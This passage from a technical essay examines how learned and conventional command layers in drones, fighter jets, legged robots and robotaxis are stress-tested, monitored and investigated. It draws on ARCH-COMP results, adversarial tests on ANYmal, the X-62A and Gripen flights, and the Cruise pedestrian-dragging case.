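"Always A" takes the smallest margin of A over the period, and "eventually A" takes the largest. Suppose a drone must get its tilt below 10 degrees within three seconds of a recovery command and then keep it there for one second. The margin is

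max over t from 0 to 3 of [min over s from t to t + 1 of (10° − |tilt(s)|)].

If the tilt still reaches 14 degrees during the drone's best second, the margin is −4 degrees.

A conditional requirement can be too easy to meet. For example, "If the pilot commands level flight, the aircraft levels" is met on any flight where the pilot never gives that command. To avoid this, Müller and colleagues first search for scenarios where the condition arises, and only then for violations. In their ship scenarios, they also require the other ship to obey the rules, so that any violation is the fault of the controller being tested. A search for command-layer failures should similarly restrict the sender to commands that a competent pilot or planner might give.

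### Random trials, guided search and proof

The simplest search draws conditions at random. If 1,000 independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, but only for conditions drawn in the same way. An optimiser chooses each run based on how close earlier runs came to failure. A learned adversary is a policy trained to cause failures by choosing each disturbance based on the machine's current state. This suits long sequences, but the adversary must be retrained for each system.

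Formal verification calculates a set that contains every state the model can reach, and checks that the whole set meets the requirement. For the toppling machine with u = −2x, a single calculation can show that all starting points between 0.3 and 0.5 move towards zero at a rate between 0.3 and 0.5. But a tool that bounds x and u separately, without accounting for how u depends on x, gives a rate between 0.1 and 0.7. Such errors accumulate, and the calculated set may eventually include a crash that no actual run could reach. Keeping the bounds tight is a large part of the difficulty in verifying neural networks.

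| Method | If it finds a failure | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials | An example and an estimate of frequency | An upper limit on the rate, for the conditions sampled |
| Optimisation | An example | No guarantee |
| Learned adversary | A strategy that reacts to the machine | No guarantee; the adversary may have trained badly |
| Formal verification | Possibly a false alarm from loose bounds | A proof, for the model and ranges used |

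The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares such tools on shared problems. In its falsification category, each tool gets ten attempts per requirement, normally with up to 1,500 simulations each. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) includes random sampling as a baseline. On a car's automatic transmission, random sampling found inputs that broke a limit on engine speed in all ten attempts, after about eight simulations on average. It never found inputs that broke a limit on the car's speed, whereas ForeSee, an optimisation tool, did so in eight of its ten attempts, after 473 simulations on average.

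In another problem, a neural network holds a magnet in the air at a commanded position. Random sampling found a violation in every attempt when the tolerance was about 3% of the commanded position, but in none when it was about 4%. ForeSee still found violations at 4% in nine attempts out of ten. Slightly loosening a requirement can therefore prevent random testing from finding violations that still exist. For another requirement on the same controller, no tool with a reported result found a violation when it could shape the inputs freely, but this doesn't prove that none exists.

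One of the two tools new in 2026 uses reinforcement learning to choose inputs, and the other prompts OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose them based on the margins from earlier tests. An older tool, Part-X, divides the input space into regions and estimates the probability of failures in each. Its guarantees are probabilistic and depend on a statistical model of the margin between tested points.

A separate category covers formal verification of systems with neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) describes better results than the year before and speed-ups of up to tenfold. In 2026, the category had four tools and 12 problems. A walking policy would be much harder to verify, because the proof would also have to cover every way the feet can meet the ground.

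### The F-16 benchmark

One of the competition's problems is based on a simulated F-16, which Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues published with its code in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (2018). Its conventional command layer, called the inner-loop controller, turns commands for vertical acceleration and roll rate into movements of the control surfaces. An outer loop sends those commands. To avoid the ground, it waits briefly, then commands the aircraft to roll its wings level and pull up at 5 g until the nose is above the horizon.

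In the standard case, the aircraft starts at 3,600 feet and 540 feet per second, with its nose 72 degrees down and its wings banked 45 degrees. By the earlier formula for ground-collision avoidance, a 5 g pull-up loses roughly 1,500 feet of altitude. That leaves about four seconds for the delay, the roll and the build-up of load. Other cases move the centre of gravity or change the aerodynamic coefficients by up to 55%. These cases can reveal a wrong mapping because the inner loop's gains stay fixed at values chosen for one flight condition.

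The benchmark covers other mechanisms less well. The inner loop has three integrators, but none of the published cases varies their starting values, so an aircraft never begins its recovery with error stored from an earlier manoeuvre. The benchmark also lacks actuator models, which Heidlauf and colleagues list as a possible later addition, so a search cannot find failures caused by slow control surfaces. The competition's version varies only the starting roll, pitch and heading. Heading should make no difference over flat ground, so the search is effectively over roll and pitch.

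### A learned adversary against ANYmal

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained adversaries to make the four-legged robot ANYmal fall. They attacked two walking policies, a simple one without vision and a much stronger one that a team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in tunnels and caves.

An adversary loses a point for each time step in which the robot has not failed. To guide its search, it also receives a reward of

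c₁g_z + c₂(ω_x² + ω_y²) + c₃ Σ max(|τ_j|/τ_lim,j − 1, 0).

Here g_z rises as the robot tips over, ω_x and ω_y are its roll and pitch rates, and the sum counts joint torques above their limits. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ weight the terms. Rewarding the adversary only for lowering the walking policy's reward did not work, because the adversary learned to make the robot walk badly rather than fall. Shi and colleagues also penalised large network weights, because adversaries otherwise tended to flip between extreme values, which real disturbances seldom do.

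The simple policy made a simulated robot walk forward at 0.4 metres per second on flat ground. Four standard tests pushed the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. The tests used a constant push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum-force pushes that changed at the same interval, and a short impact. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary, with the same force limit, made the robot fall every time.

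These results are compatible because the 1,000 trials put an upper bound on how often such random pushes cause a fall but cannot rule out a harmful sequence. The standard tests also changed their pushes far more slowly than the adversary did, so they could not have produced its fast sequences. Random pushes that changed as quickly as the adversary's would have been a fairer baseline.

In a related challenge, 100 volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the simple policy. They could push the robot with joysticks and change its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and their robots stayed up for between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary limited to five changes a second needed 1.38 seconds, or about seven choices. If each choice only had to be the correct one of four diagonal directions, random guessing would get all seven right once in 16,384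 attempts.

The stronger policy is more informative about command layers because the adversary could attack its command separately. The adversary could choose forward and sideways speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second and turn rates of up to 0.5 radians per second. It could also falsify the measured orientation by up to 3 degrees, or push each foot with up to 15 newtons along each axis, about 3% of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. Each quantity took at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to its maximum.

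Command changes, orientation errors and pushes caused no falls on their own, but any two of them together did. Within the modest ranges tested, the policy apparently handled bad commands as long as its measurements were correct and nothing disturbed its feet. A test that varied one factor at a time would have missed these failures. The failed attack on the command alone does not prove that bad commands alone can't cause a fall, and the command range was well below the speeds that many walking policies accept.

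Shi and colleagues then tested the combination of commands and orientation errors on the real robot, on flat ground. With errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance, as it had in simulation, and a safety stop ended the trial before the robot could damage itself. With the errors scaled down to 2 degrees, it stayed upright in both settings. The size of the attack was realistic, because the real robot's orientation estimate had peak errors of almost 3 degrees even indoors on flat ground. The timing was less realistic, because natural errors do not respond to the robot's state. The 2-degree result applies only to this attack, and another might succeed with smaller errors.

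After the stronger policy was trained further in simulation, with a 5% probability of exposure to the adversary, new adversaries failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood the renewed attacks and additional pushes. Its average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 metres per second. However, such retraining can leave weaknesses. The simple policy, retrained against an adversary that pushed mainly from one side, still fell when a new adversary pushed from the other.

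The method also toppled a simulated robot run by a conventional predictive controller, using commands and orientation errors within the same ranges. The weakness is therefore not unique to neural networks, though this single demonstration does not show which kind of controller is more robust.

Later work makes the search a regular part of training, as Maslennikov and colleagues did with their two-legged robot. Müller and colleagues run an optimiser throughout training to find traffic situations in which the current ship controller breaks a rule, and add them to a pool of training situations. New situations replace the oldest, so the pool reflects the controller's current weaknesses. In simulated encounters between two ships, this made the controller follow the rules more consistently.

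### Signals of a failing command layer

A machine in operation can compare what it commanded with what happened. The tracking error is the difference between the commanded and actual motion. The prediction error is the difference between the actual motion and the motion a model predicts from the signals sent to the actuators. Together, these errors help separate several causes.

| Tracking error | Prediction error | Likely situation |
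|---|---|---|
| Large | Small, actuators at a limit | The command exceeds the remaining control authority |
| Large | Small, actuators not at a limit | The layer is withholding authority or misapplying it |
| Large | Large | Damaged actuator, wrong model or false measurement |
| Small | Large | The layer is compensating for a fault |

The last combination is easy to miss because the machine still does what it should. An integrator can compensate for a weakening motor until the motor saturates. The tracking error grows only then, so an alarm based on that error alone would come when little control authority remains.

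A brief tracking error is normal after any sudden command, so a monitor usually waits for the error to persist. This delay is riskier on an unstable machine. If the toppling machine's actuator silently stops at zero when x = 0.5, x passes 1 after 0.69 seconds, so a monitor that waits one second raises the alarm too late.

Saturation time, the length of time an actuator has spent at its limit, is also ambiguous. The toppling machine needs 2.3 seconds of full effort to recover from x = 0.9, so an alarm set at two seconds would interrupt a successful recovery. It is more useful to check whether the error shrinks during saturation and whether the actuator is at the right limit. At Eglin, the F-35's stabilisers were fully deflected, but in the direction opposite to the pilot's command.

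An estimate of remaining authority could give an earlier warning. If the toppling machine's actuator has effectiveness b, so that dx/dt = x + bu, then x can return towards zero no faster than b − |x|. The machine cannot recover once b − |x| reaches zero. A healthy actuator has b = 1, but b may fall with wear or a drained battery, and the monitor can estimate b only while the actuator is in use. An actuator held in reserve for emergencies therefore needs an occasional test movement.

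These signals work whether or not the command layer contains a neural network, but they require commands with a known meaning. No one can calculate a tracking error for a latent vector passed between two networks. A large tracking error can also occur without a failure, as when a walking policy protects the robot by stopping at a ledge.

### A balancing wheel that measures its own authority

In *Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation*, Harwani, Navarkar and colleagues (2026) describe a supervisor that estimates remaining authority in this way. Their machine is a commercial one-wheeled board with a built-in balance controller that they cannot inspect or command. They added a sliding weight to make the board speed up or brake, and a flywheel to turn it.

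The flywheel turns the board only if its torque overcomes the friction between tyre and floor. Its maximum torque is 0.123 newton-metres. On wood treated with talc, the torque needed had a fitted average of 0.117 newton-metres and a standard deviation of 0.018, so a full-strength pulse would turn the board about 64% of the time. The high-friction surface in the simulations raises the average to 0.157, which lowers the chance to about 3%.

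After each pulse, the supervisor checks whether the board rotated and updates its friction estimate. If the estimated chance of a turn drops below 10%, it stops the board and abandons the mission. It also predicts the board's braking path and brakes if that path would leave the permitted area or come too close to a person. One version uses average values for the board's response, and a more cautious one allows for errors in those values and updates its friction estimate.

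Harwani and colleagues built the hardware and took measurements from it, but tested the supervisors only in simulation. The table gives the results, in per cent, of 500 missions per supervisor on the high-friction surface.

| Supervisor | Completed safely | Violated a limit | Ran out of time | Aborted safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores friction | 0 | 6.8 | 93.2 | 0 |
| Average values | 1.4 | 2.0 | 96.6 | 0 |
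| Cautious | 0.4 | 0 | 5.0 | 94.6 |

The cautious supervisor typically aborted after about 30 seconds. On the talc-treated wood it completed 92.6% of missions and aborted only 1.6%, so it did not avoid violations merely by not moving. Harwani and colleagues also report violations in 67.2% of missions for another baseline, which used full-strength pulses and underestimated the stopping distance. They do not state the surface for this result, but the baseline completed 28.6% of its missions, which would be surprising on the high-friction surface. It is therefore safer to compare the cautious supervisor's 0% with the 6.8% and 2.0% in the table.

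A monitor can track one actuator's authority well and still fail because it relies too heavily on another. The abort here is safe only because the board can still brake when it can no longer turn, and the braking model is the less certain part. The team measured the speed the board reaches for a given weight shift but assumed how quickly it reaches that speed. When they simulated a board whose speed keeps rising for as long as the weight is off centre, both supervisors that account for friction violated limits in at least 99% of missions. The friction model also rests on only 19 usable pulses, four of which turned the board.

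### Falling back when vision becomes unfamiliar

Legged robots that see the ground ahead can jump gaps and climb platforms, but a dirty camera or a reflection can mislead them. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-legged robot a way to stop using its camera. One network turns the depth images into a short numerical description of the terrain and estimates how uncertain each number is. A second network, the gate, uses that uncertainty and other internal signals to produce a score between 0 and 1. If the score falls below 0.5, the robot ignores the terrain description and walks using only its joint and body sensors. It uses vision again only when the score reaches 0.8, and the gap between the two thresholds keeps it from switching back and forth.

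Switching vision off helps only if the policy has learned to walk without it, so the policy that taught the robot lost its terrain information at random times during training. The team compared the full method with two others in simulation, under strong visual disturbances on ordinary terrain such as slopes and stairs. Without this practice, the robot never crossed the terrain. With the practice but without the gate or the uncertainty estimate, it succeeded in 85% of trials on average over five terrains. The full method reached 99%. Most of the benefit therefore came from practising the fallback, with a smaller but useful gain from the detector.

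The researchers covered a real robot's camera, shone a flashlight into it, waved a mirror in front of it and corrupted its images in software. The robot failed only on stairs with strong artificial motion blur, where it succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 metres per second and two of five at 1 metre per second.

This fallback suits walking better than jumping. A robot that loses its vision just before a gap cannot feel where the far edge is, so Wang and colleagues left such obstacles out of the disturbance test. The gate detects only unfamiliar images, so detecting a worn motor or an impossible command would require another monitor.

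### A test protocol for a command layer

The methods above can be combined into a test of whether a command layer loses recoverable states. For a quadrotor, a suitable requirement is the earlier one about tilt, together with staying above the ground. The tester then varies five groups of conditions:

- the drone's tilt, rotation, speed and height;
- the recovery command and the commands in the two seconds before it;
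- the values stored in integrators, filters and any network memory;
- the strength, speed and delay of each motor, including uneven wear and a low battery;
- false measurements and wrong modes, such as an on-ground mode in the air.

The tester has to vary these quantities together. A sweep of tilt alone would miss failures that occur only because an earlier command left a slow motor at the wrong speed. Testing every combination is impractical, since twelve quantities with five values each give 244 million. Random trials can estimate how often failures occur, and an optimiser or a learned adversary can then search for rarer ones. Wrong modes need deliberate trials, because a failure may not show in the margin until the mode changes. The actuator limits should come from measurements. Wang and colleagues found that, in aggressive motions, their simulated robot matched the real one much better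 with a torque limit of 30 newton-metres than with the advertised 45.

For each failure, the tester restores the exact starting condition and searches for another command that works. The tester then bypasses the command layer and searches for motor signals that recover the drone. The controller sending these signals gets the true state and may ignore software limits, but it has the same worn motors and hardware delays.

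| Ordinary recovery command | Best other command found | Direct motor signals | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Recovers | Not needed | The layer allows recovery, but only with an unusual command |
| Fails | Fails | Recover | The layer probably lost a recoverable state |
| Fails | Fails | Fail | Undecided; the state may be unrecoverable |

On the toppling machine with the layer that caps |u| at 0.8, this test would show that the layer loses the outer 20% of the recoverable range. Direct control may recover only because it has the true state. The tester can check this by giving the layer the true state too, and if the layer then succeeds, its earlier failure was a measurement problem.

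The same runs can test the monitors. The tester works backward from the crash in small steps and tries direct recovery from each point. The latest point from which recovery works is roughly the last moment when anything could have saved the drone. The alarm has to come early enough before that moment for the actual backup to take over, and it should not go off in most runs that recover without help. The tester then needs to repeat a few of the failures on a real drone, on a tether or over a net, because a simulator can have the same wrong model of the motors as the command layer.

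## What the record of learned systems in use shows

Learned systems have flown full-size fighters and driven cars without a human at the wheel, but outsiders can judge only a few of these cases because whoever holds the logs decides how much to publish. The fighters flew within limits that a conventional safety system enforced, and no loss of control was reported. The best-documented accident involved a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. Most of the evidence points to a wrong estimate of the victim's position, although the accident looks like a failure to translate a command to reach safety into appropriate actions.

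### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A, a modified F-16 also called VISTA, carried the guardrail tests. In December 2022, developers in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, uploaded AI agents to the jet and flew them over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports that an agent flew for more than 17 hours that month. Mock dogfights against a piloted F-16 followed in 2023. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart.

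An official quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* said the agents sent their commands into VISTA's existing flight controls. Kohler's official account does not list the commands. They were plausibly throttle, roll rate and load factor, which a network trained by reinforcement learning used to fly a simulated X-62A in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024). The guardrail tests used roll rate and load factor on the real jet. If the ACE agents used these commands, they sat above a conventional command layer, like the drone policies that command thrust and body rates.

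In that layer, Lockheed Martin's software accepts the commands, and a model-following algorithm lets the jet imitate other aircraft. Such an algorithm typically calculates how the imitated aircraft would respond, then moves the real control surfaces to reproduce that response. If the imitated aircraft can roll faster than an F-16, the surfaces saturate and the jet rolls more slowly than commanded. The simulation system that hosts this layer runs alongside the original flight control computer rather than replacing it, according to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*.

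A separate system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits. Engineers first proved it in the late 1990s. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for ACE, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". The team left this system unchanged when it put learned agents on the jet. Gray says the team rated all of these tests low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

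Kohler reports that the safety pilots never used their switch during the dogfights. DARPA's programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they had not needed to take control in the 21 earlier missions either. But a trip disengages an agent without pilot action, so an unused switch does not rule out trips. A count of trips, with the agent's last commands and the control surface positions, would be better evidence about the command layer.

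Even without any trips, 21 missions would be a small sample. If they were independent trials of one system, zero takeovers would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a takeover rate of up to 13% per mission. But by Kohler's count, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the missions were not trials of one system.

The agents were also trained at first without a rule against overloading the airframe. They beat human pilots in these early simulations, and the developers added the rule only before the live flights. The way they added it matters because an agent retrained with the rule can plan turns that stay within it, whereas clipping an agent's commands without retraining would make the aircraft turn wider than the agent planned.

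The ACE flights are good evidence that a learned agent can manoeuvre a fighter hard through a conventional command layer, but they show little about recovery near the edge of the recoverable set, because the safety trips were meant to disengage the agent before the jet got that far. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes later tests of missile-evasion software, again with test pilots who can disengage it. Evading a missile can require all the turning performance a jet has, so records of safety trips from those flights would be especially informative.

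### Centaur on the Gripen E, and an older experiment

Saab and the German company Helsing flew an AI agent called Centaur on a Gripen E in May and June 2025. According to Saab's announcement, carried in ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025), Centaur controlled the aircraft through manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. A safety pilot was aboard to take over if needed, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*.

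Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* reports instead that the first two flights took place "via a simulator" and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands on the third. The simulator may have supplied only the opponent, since Saab counts all three as flights and Breaking Defense reports that Centaur flew against a real Gripen D on the third. The disagreement about the pilot matters more because it affects what the flights tested. If Centaur's output went straight into the flight controls, they tested a learned commander above a conventional command layer. If a pilot carried out its instructions by hand, the pilot was part of that layer and could have softened or refused a command the aircraft could not follow.

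Neither version makes clear which quantities Centaur commanded or how the Gripen's control laws limited them. According to GovConExec, Helsing trained the agent by reinforcement learning over more than 500,000 flight hours, which were presumably simulated. How useful that training is near a limit depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduced saturation and rate limits. Combat beyond visual range also probably puts less demand on the control surfaces than a dogfight does. The flights therefore provide very little evidence about recovery, though they do show that Saab could integrate a learned agent quickly.

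In the 2000s, NASA put a neural network deeper in the control system of a modified F-15, as part of the control law. The network adapted in flight so that it could compensate for damage. NASA tested it by holding one horizontal stabiliser still to imitate a jam. With the network adapting, the pitch response generally improved, but pilots encountered a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll. This result bears more directly on learned command layers than the newer flights do, because the network helped turn the pilot's commands into surface movements while part of the control authority was missing.

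### The Cruise pullover

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the sequence for Cruise from the car's data, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of the analysis. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

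| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts as her body resists the motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
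| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The robotaxi probably could not have avoided hitting the pedestrian once the Nissan had hit her. To miss her completely, it would have had to request braking by the moment she landed in its lane. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues, however, that the robotaxi could have avoided the impact in several ways if it had recognised the danger in the next lane earlier. Exponent accepts that the robotaxi's failure to anticipate her entering the lane contributed to the collision.

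The second movement began with an error about the location of the impact. Just before contact, the lidar sensors had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view. The collision detection system used the last available track, which placed her beside the car, and classified a frontal collision as a side impact. The software had also lost its steady identification of her as a person, but Exponent found that this made no difference to what the car did after the impact, because the software responds to a collision with any non-vehicle as it would to one with a pedestrian.

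The software mistook a frontal collision for a side impact, so instead of making an emergency stop, it chose the milder response of pulling over and stopping in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map kept the software from accepting the spot. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car where it was.

The pullover was meant to bring the car to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) stresses that the dragging resulted from this attempt to improve safety. On that reading, the goal was right but the software below it chose a harmful manoeuvre, which looks like a failure to translate the goal into suitable action. If the pullover itself counts as the command, however, the motors, brakes and steering carried it out faithfully. Exponent found no fault in the actuators, sensors or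 computer hardware.

The same software would have made an emergency stop if the impact had been correctly identified as frontal, so the best reading is that a failure of state estimation led to a bad command. The case is more like the F-35A accident in Alaska, where the sensors indicated that a flying jet was on the ground, than like a saturated mixer or a wound-up integrator.

The design was still partly to blame. The car paused for only about 0.05 seconds, far too short for anyone to check what was under it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Staying put is a safe default for a car stopped in a city street with a person possibly underneath, and it doesn't require an accurate estimate of where she is. Exponent likewise concluded that an attentive human driver would not have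 continued without investigating.

The car finally stopped because a check detected that its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others. The check compared the car's motion with what free-rolling wheels should produce, a simple form of the prediction error discussed earlier, and needed no information about pedestrians. It took about four seconds from the restart to detect the difference. Traction control had intervened two seconds sooner, but wet leaves also trigger it, so a designer could not make the car stop every time traction control intervened. After a detected collision, a much lower threshold for stopping would make sense.

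It is hard to establish how much of the failure came from learned components. Exponent describes a deep-learning model that predicts how other road users will move. The software used a threshold to detect collisions and chose the stopping manoeuvre based on the type and location of the impact, but Cruise blacked out most of the details. The choice to pull over looks more like a conventional rule acting on the output of perception than a decision by a neural network.

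### Stopping a robot that has to balance

The Cruise car would have done less harm by standing still. A humanoid robot cannot reliably avoid harm that way, because its controller has to balance it continuously even when it stands. If an operator cuts the power, the joints go slack and the robot falls.

A robot stopped in mid-stride can topple even with its joints locked. If a 1.4-metre humanoid is modelled as a stiff, uniform pole, a lean of one degree grows to 45 degrees in about 1.4 seconds. If it falls fully from upright, its head hits the floor at about 6.4 metres per second. Anyone within 1.4 metres could be hit, including the person who pressed the stop button.

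An emergency stop on a conventional machine either removes power at once or lets the machine stop under control and then removes power. For a controlled stop, a humanoid could kneel or sit down first, but this takes time, floor space and a working balance controller, and the operator may be pressing the button because that controller is misbehaving. Cutting power at once works whatever the software is doing, but the robot can then no longer balance. A sensible design would probably use an independent backup controller to try to sit the robot down, and would cut power if the robot did not follow its commands within a short deadline.

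An operator who can send a learned policy only a speed cannot request a controlled stop, because a speed of zero means standing. A policy trained to get up after falls, like the one that recovered in simulation, might make the robot stand up again after an emergency stop unless something below the policy blocks the motors.

IEEE (2025) found that most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable at rest. The British standards body BSI notes that the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude robots that balance actively, and that those for industrial robots do not address the risks of mobility. ISO is drafting a standard for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, ISO 25785-1, which was a committee draft in mid-2026. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year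 timeline, so publication would come around mid-2028. Novanta sells components to robot makers and takes part in the working group.

The draft covers industrial environments. The scope published by the German standards body DIN lists household, medical and military robots as examples of non-industrial use, so a humanoid sold for the home would need other rules. An industry analyst points out in *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* that, until such standards exist, companies that deploy two-legged robots bear the risk of injury and damage from falls themselves.

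### Why few confirmed cases do not establish a low rate

To confirm a failed translation, an investigator needs the command, the signals that reached the actuators, the measured motion, and enough knowledge of the actuators' limits to show that recovery was still possible. The official accounts of the X-62A flights report the number of flights and that no pilot took over. The Cruise analysis gives far more detail, including times, speeds and steering angles, but redactions hide much of the logic connecting them. Exponent also relied on data that Cruise supplied.

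Even these details became public only after a dispute over what Cruise had disclosed. On the night of the crash, Cruise's communications team drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. The team did not yet know that the car had then pulled over. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew, but Cruise's representatives did not mention it aloud when they briefed officials. They relied on a video, and connection problems in three meetings probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. California suspended the company's permit three weeks after the crash.

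The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated these disclosures and concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise had intentionally misled regulators. Its lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors but none of the regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

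A database built from the first account would have recorded an unavoidable collision but not the car's response to it. Incidents that injure nobody are even less likely to be classified correctly. For example, if a humanoid robot falls in a warehouse after not following a command to step back, the staff may pick it up and restart it.

Published investigations may cover only a small fraction of failures. Suppose that command layers lose a recoverable state 100 times, operators notice something odd in half of these cases, suitable logs survive in 40% of those, and a tenth of the cases with logs lead to a published investigation. That would leave two confirmed cases. The percentages are invented, but an outsider who sees two cases cannot tell whether the true number is two or several hundred.

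Even a complete count of failures would need the right denominator to measure risk. Cruise said that this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. But the risk of the pullover depends on how often a car pulled over after hitting somebody, which may have been only a handful of times. For an aircraft or a walking robot, failures should be compared with the number of recovery commands sent near an operating limit. An operator could automatically count those commands and the share that led to recovery, then publish both figures without revealing how the controller works.
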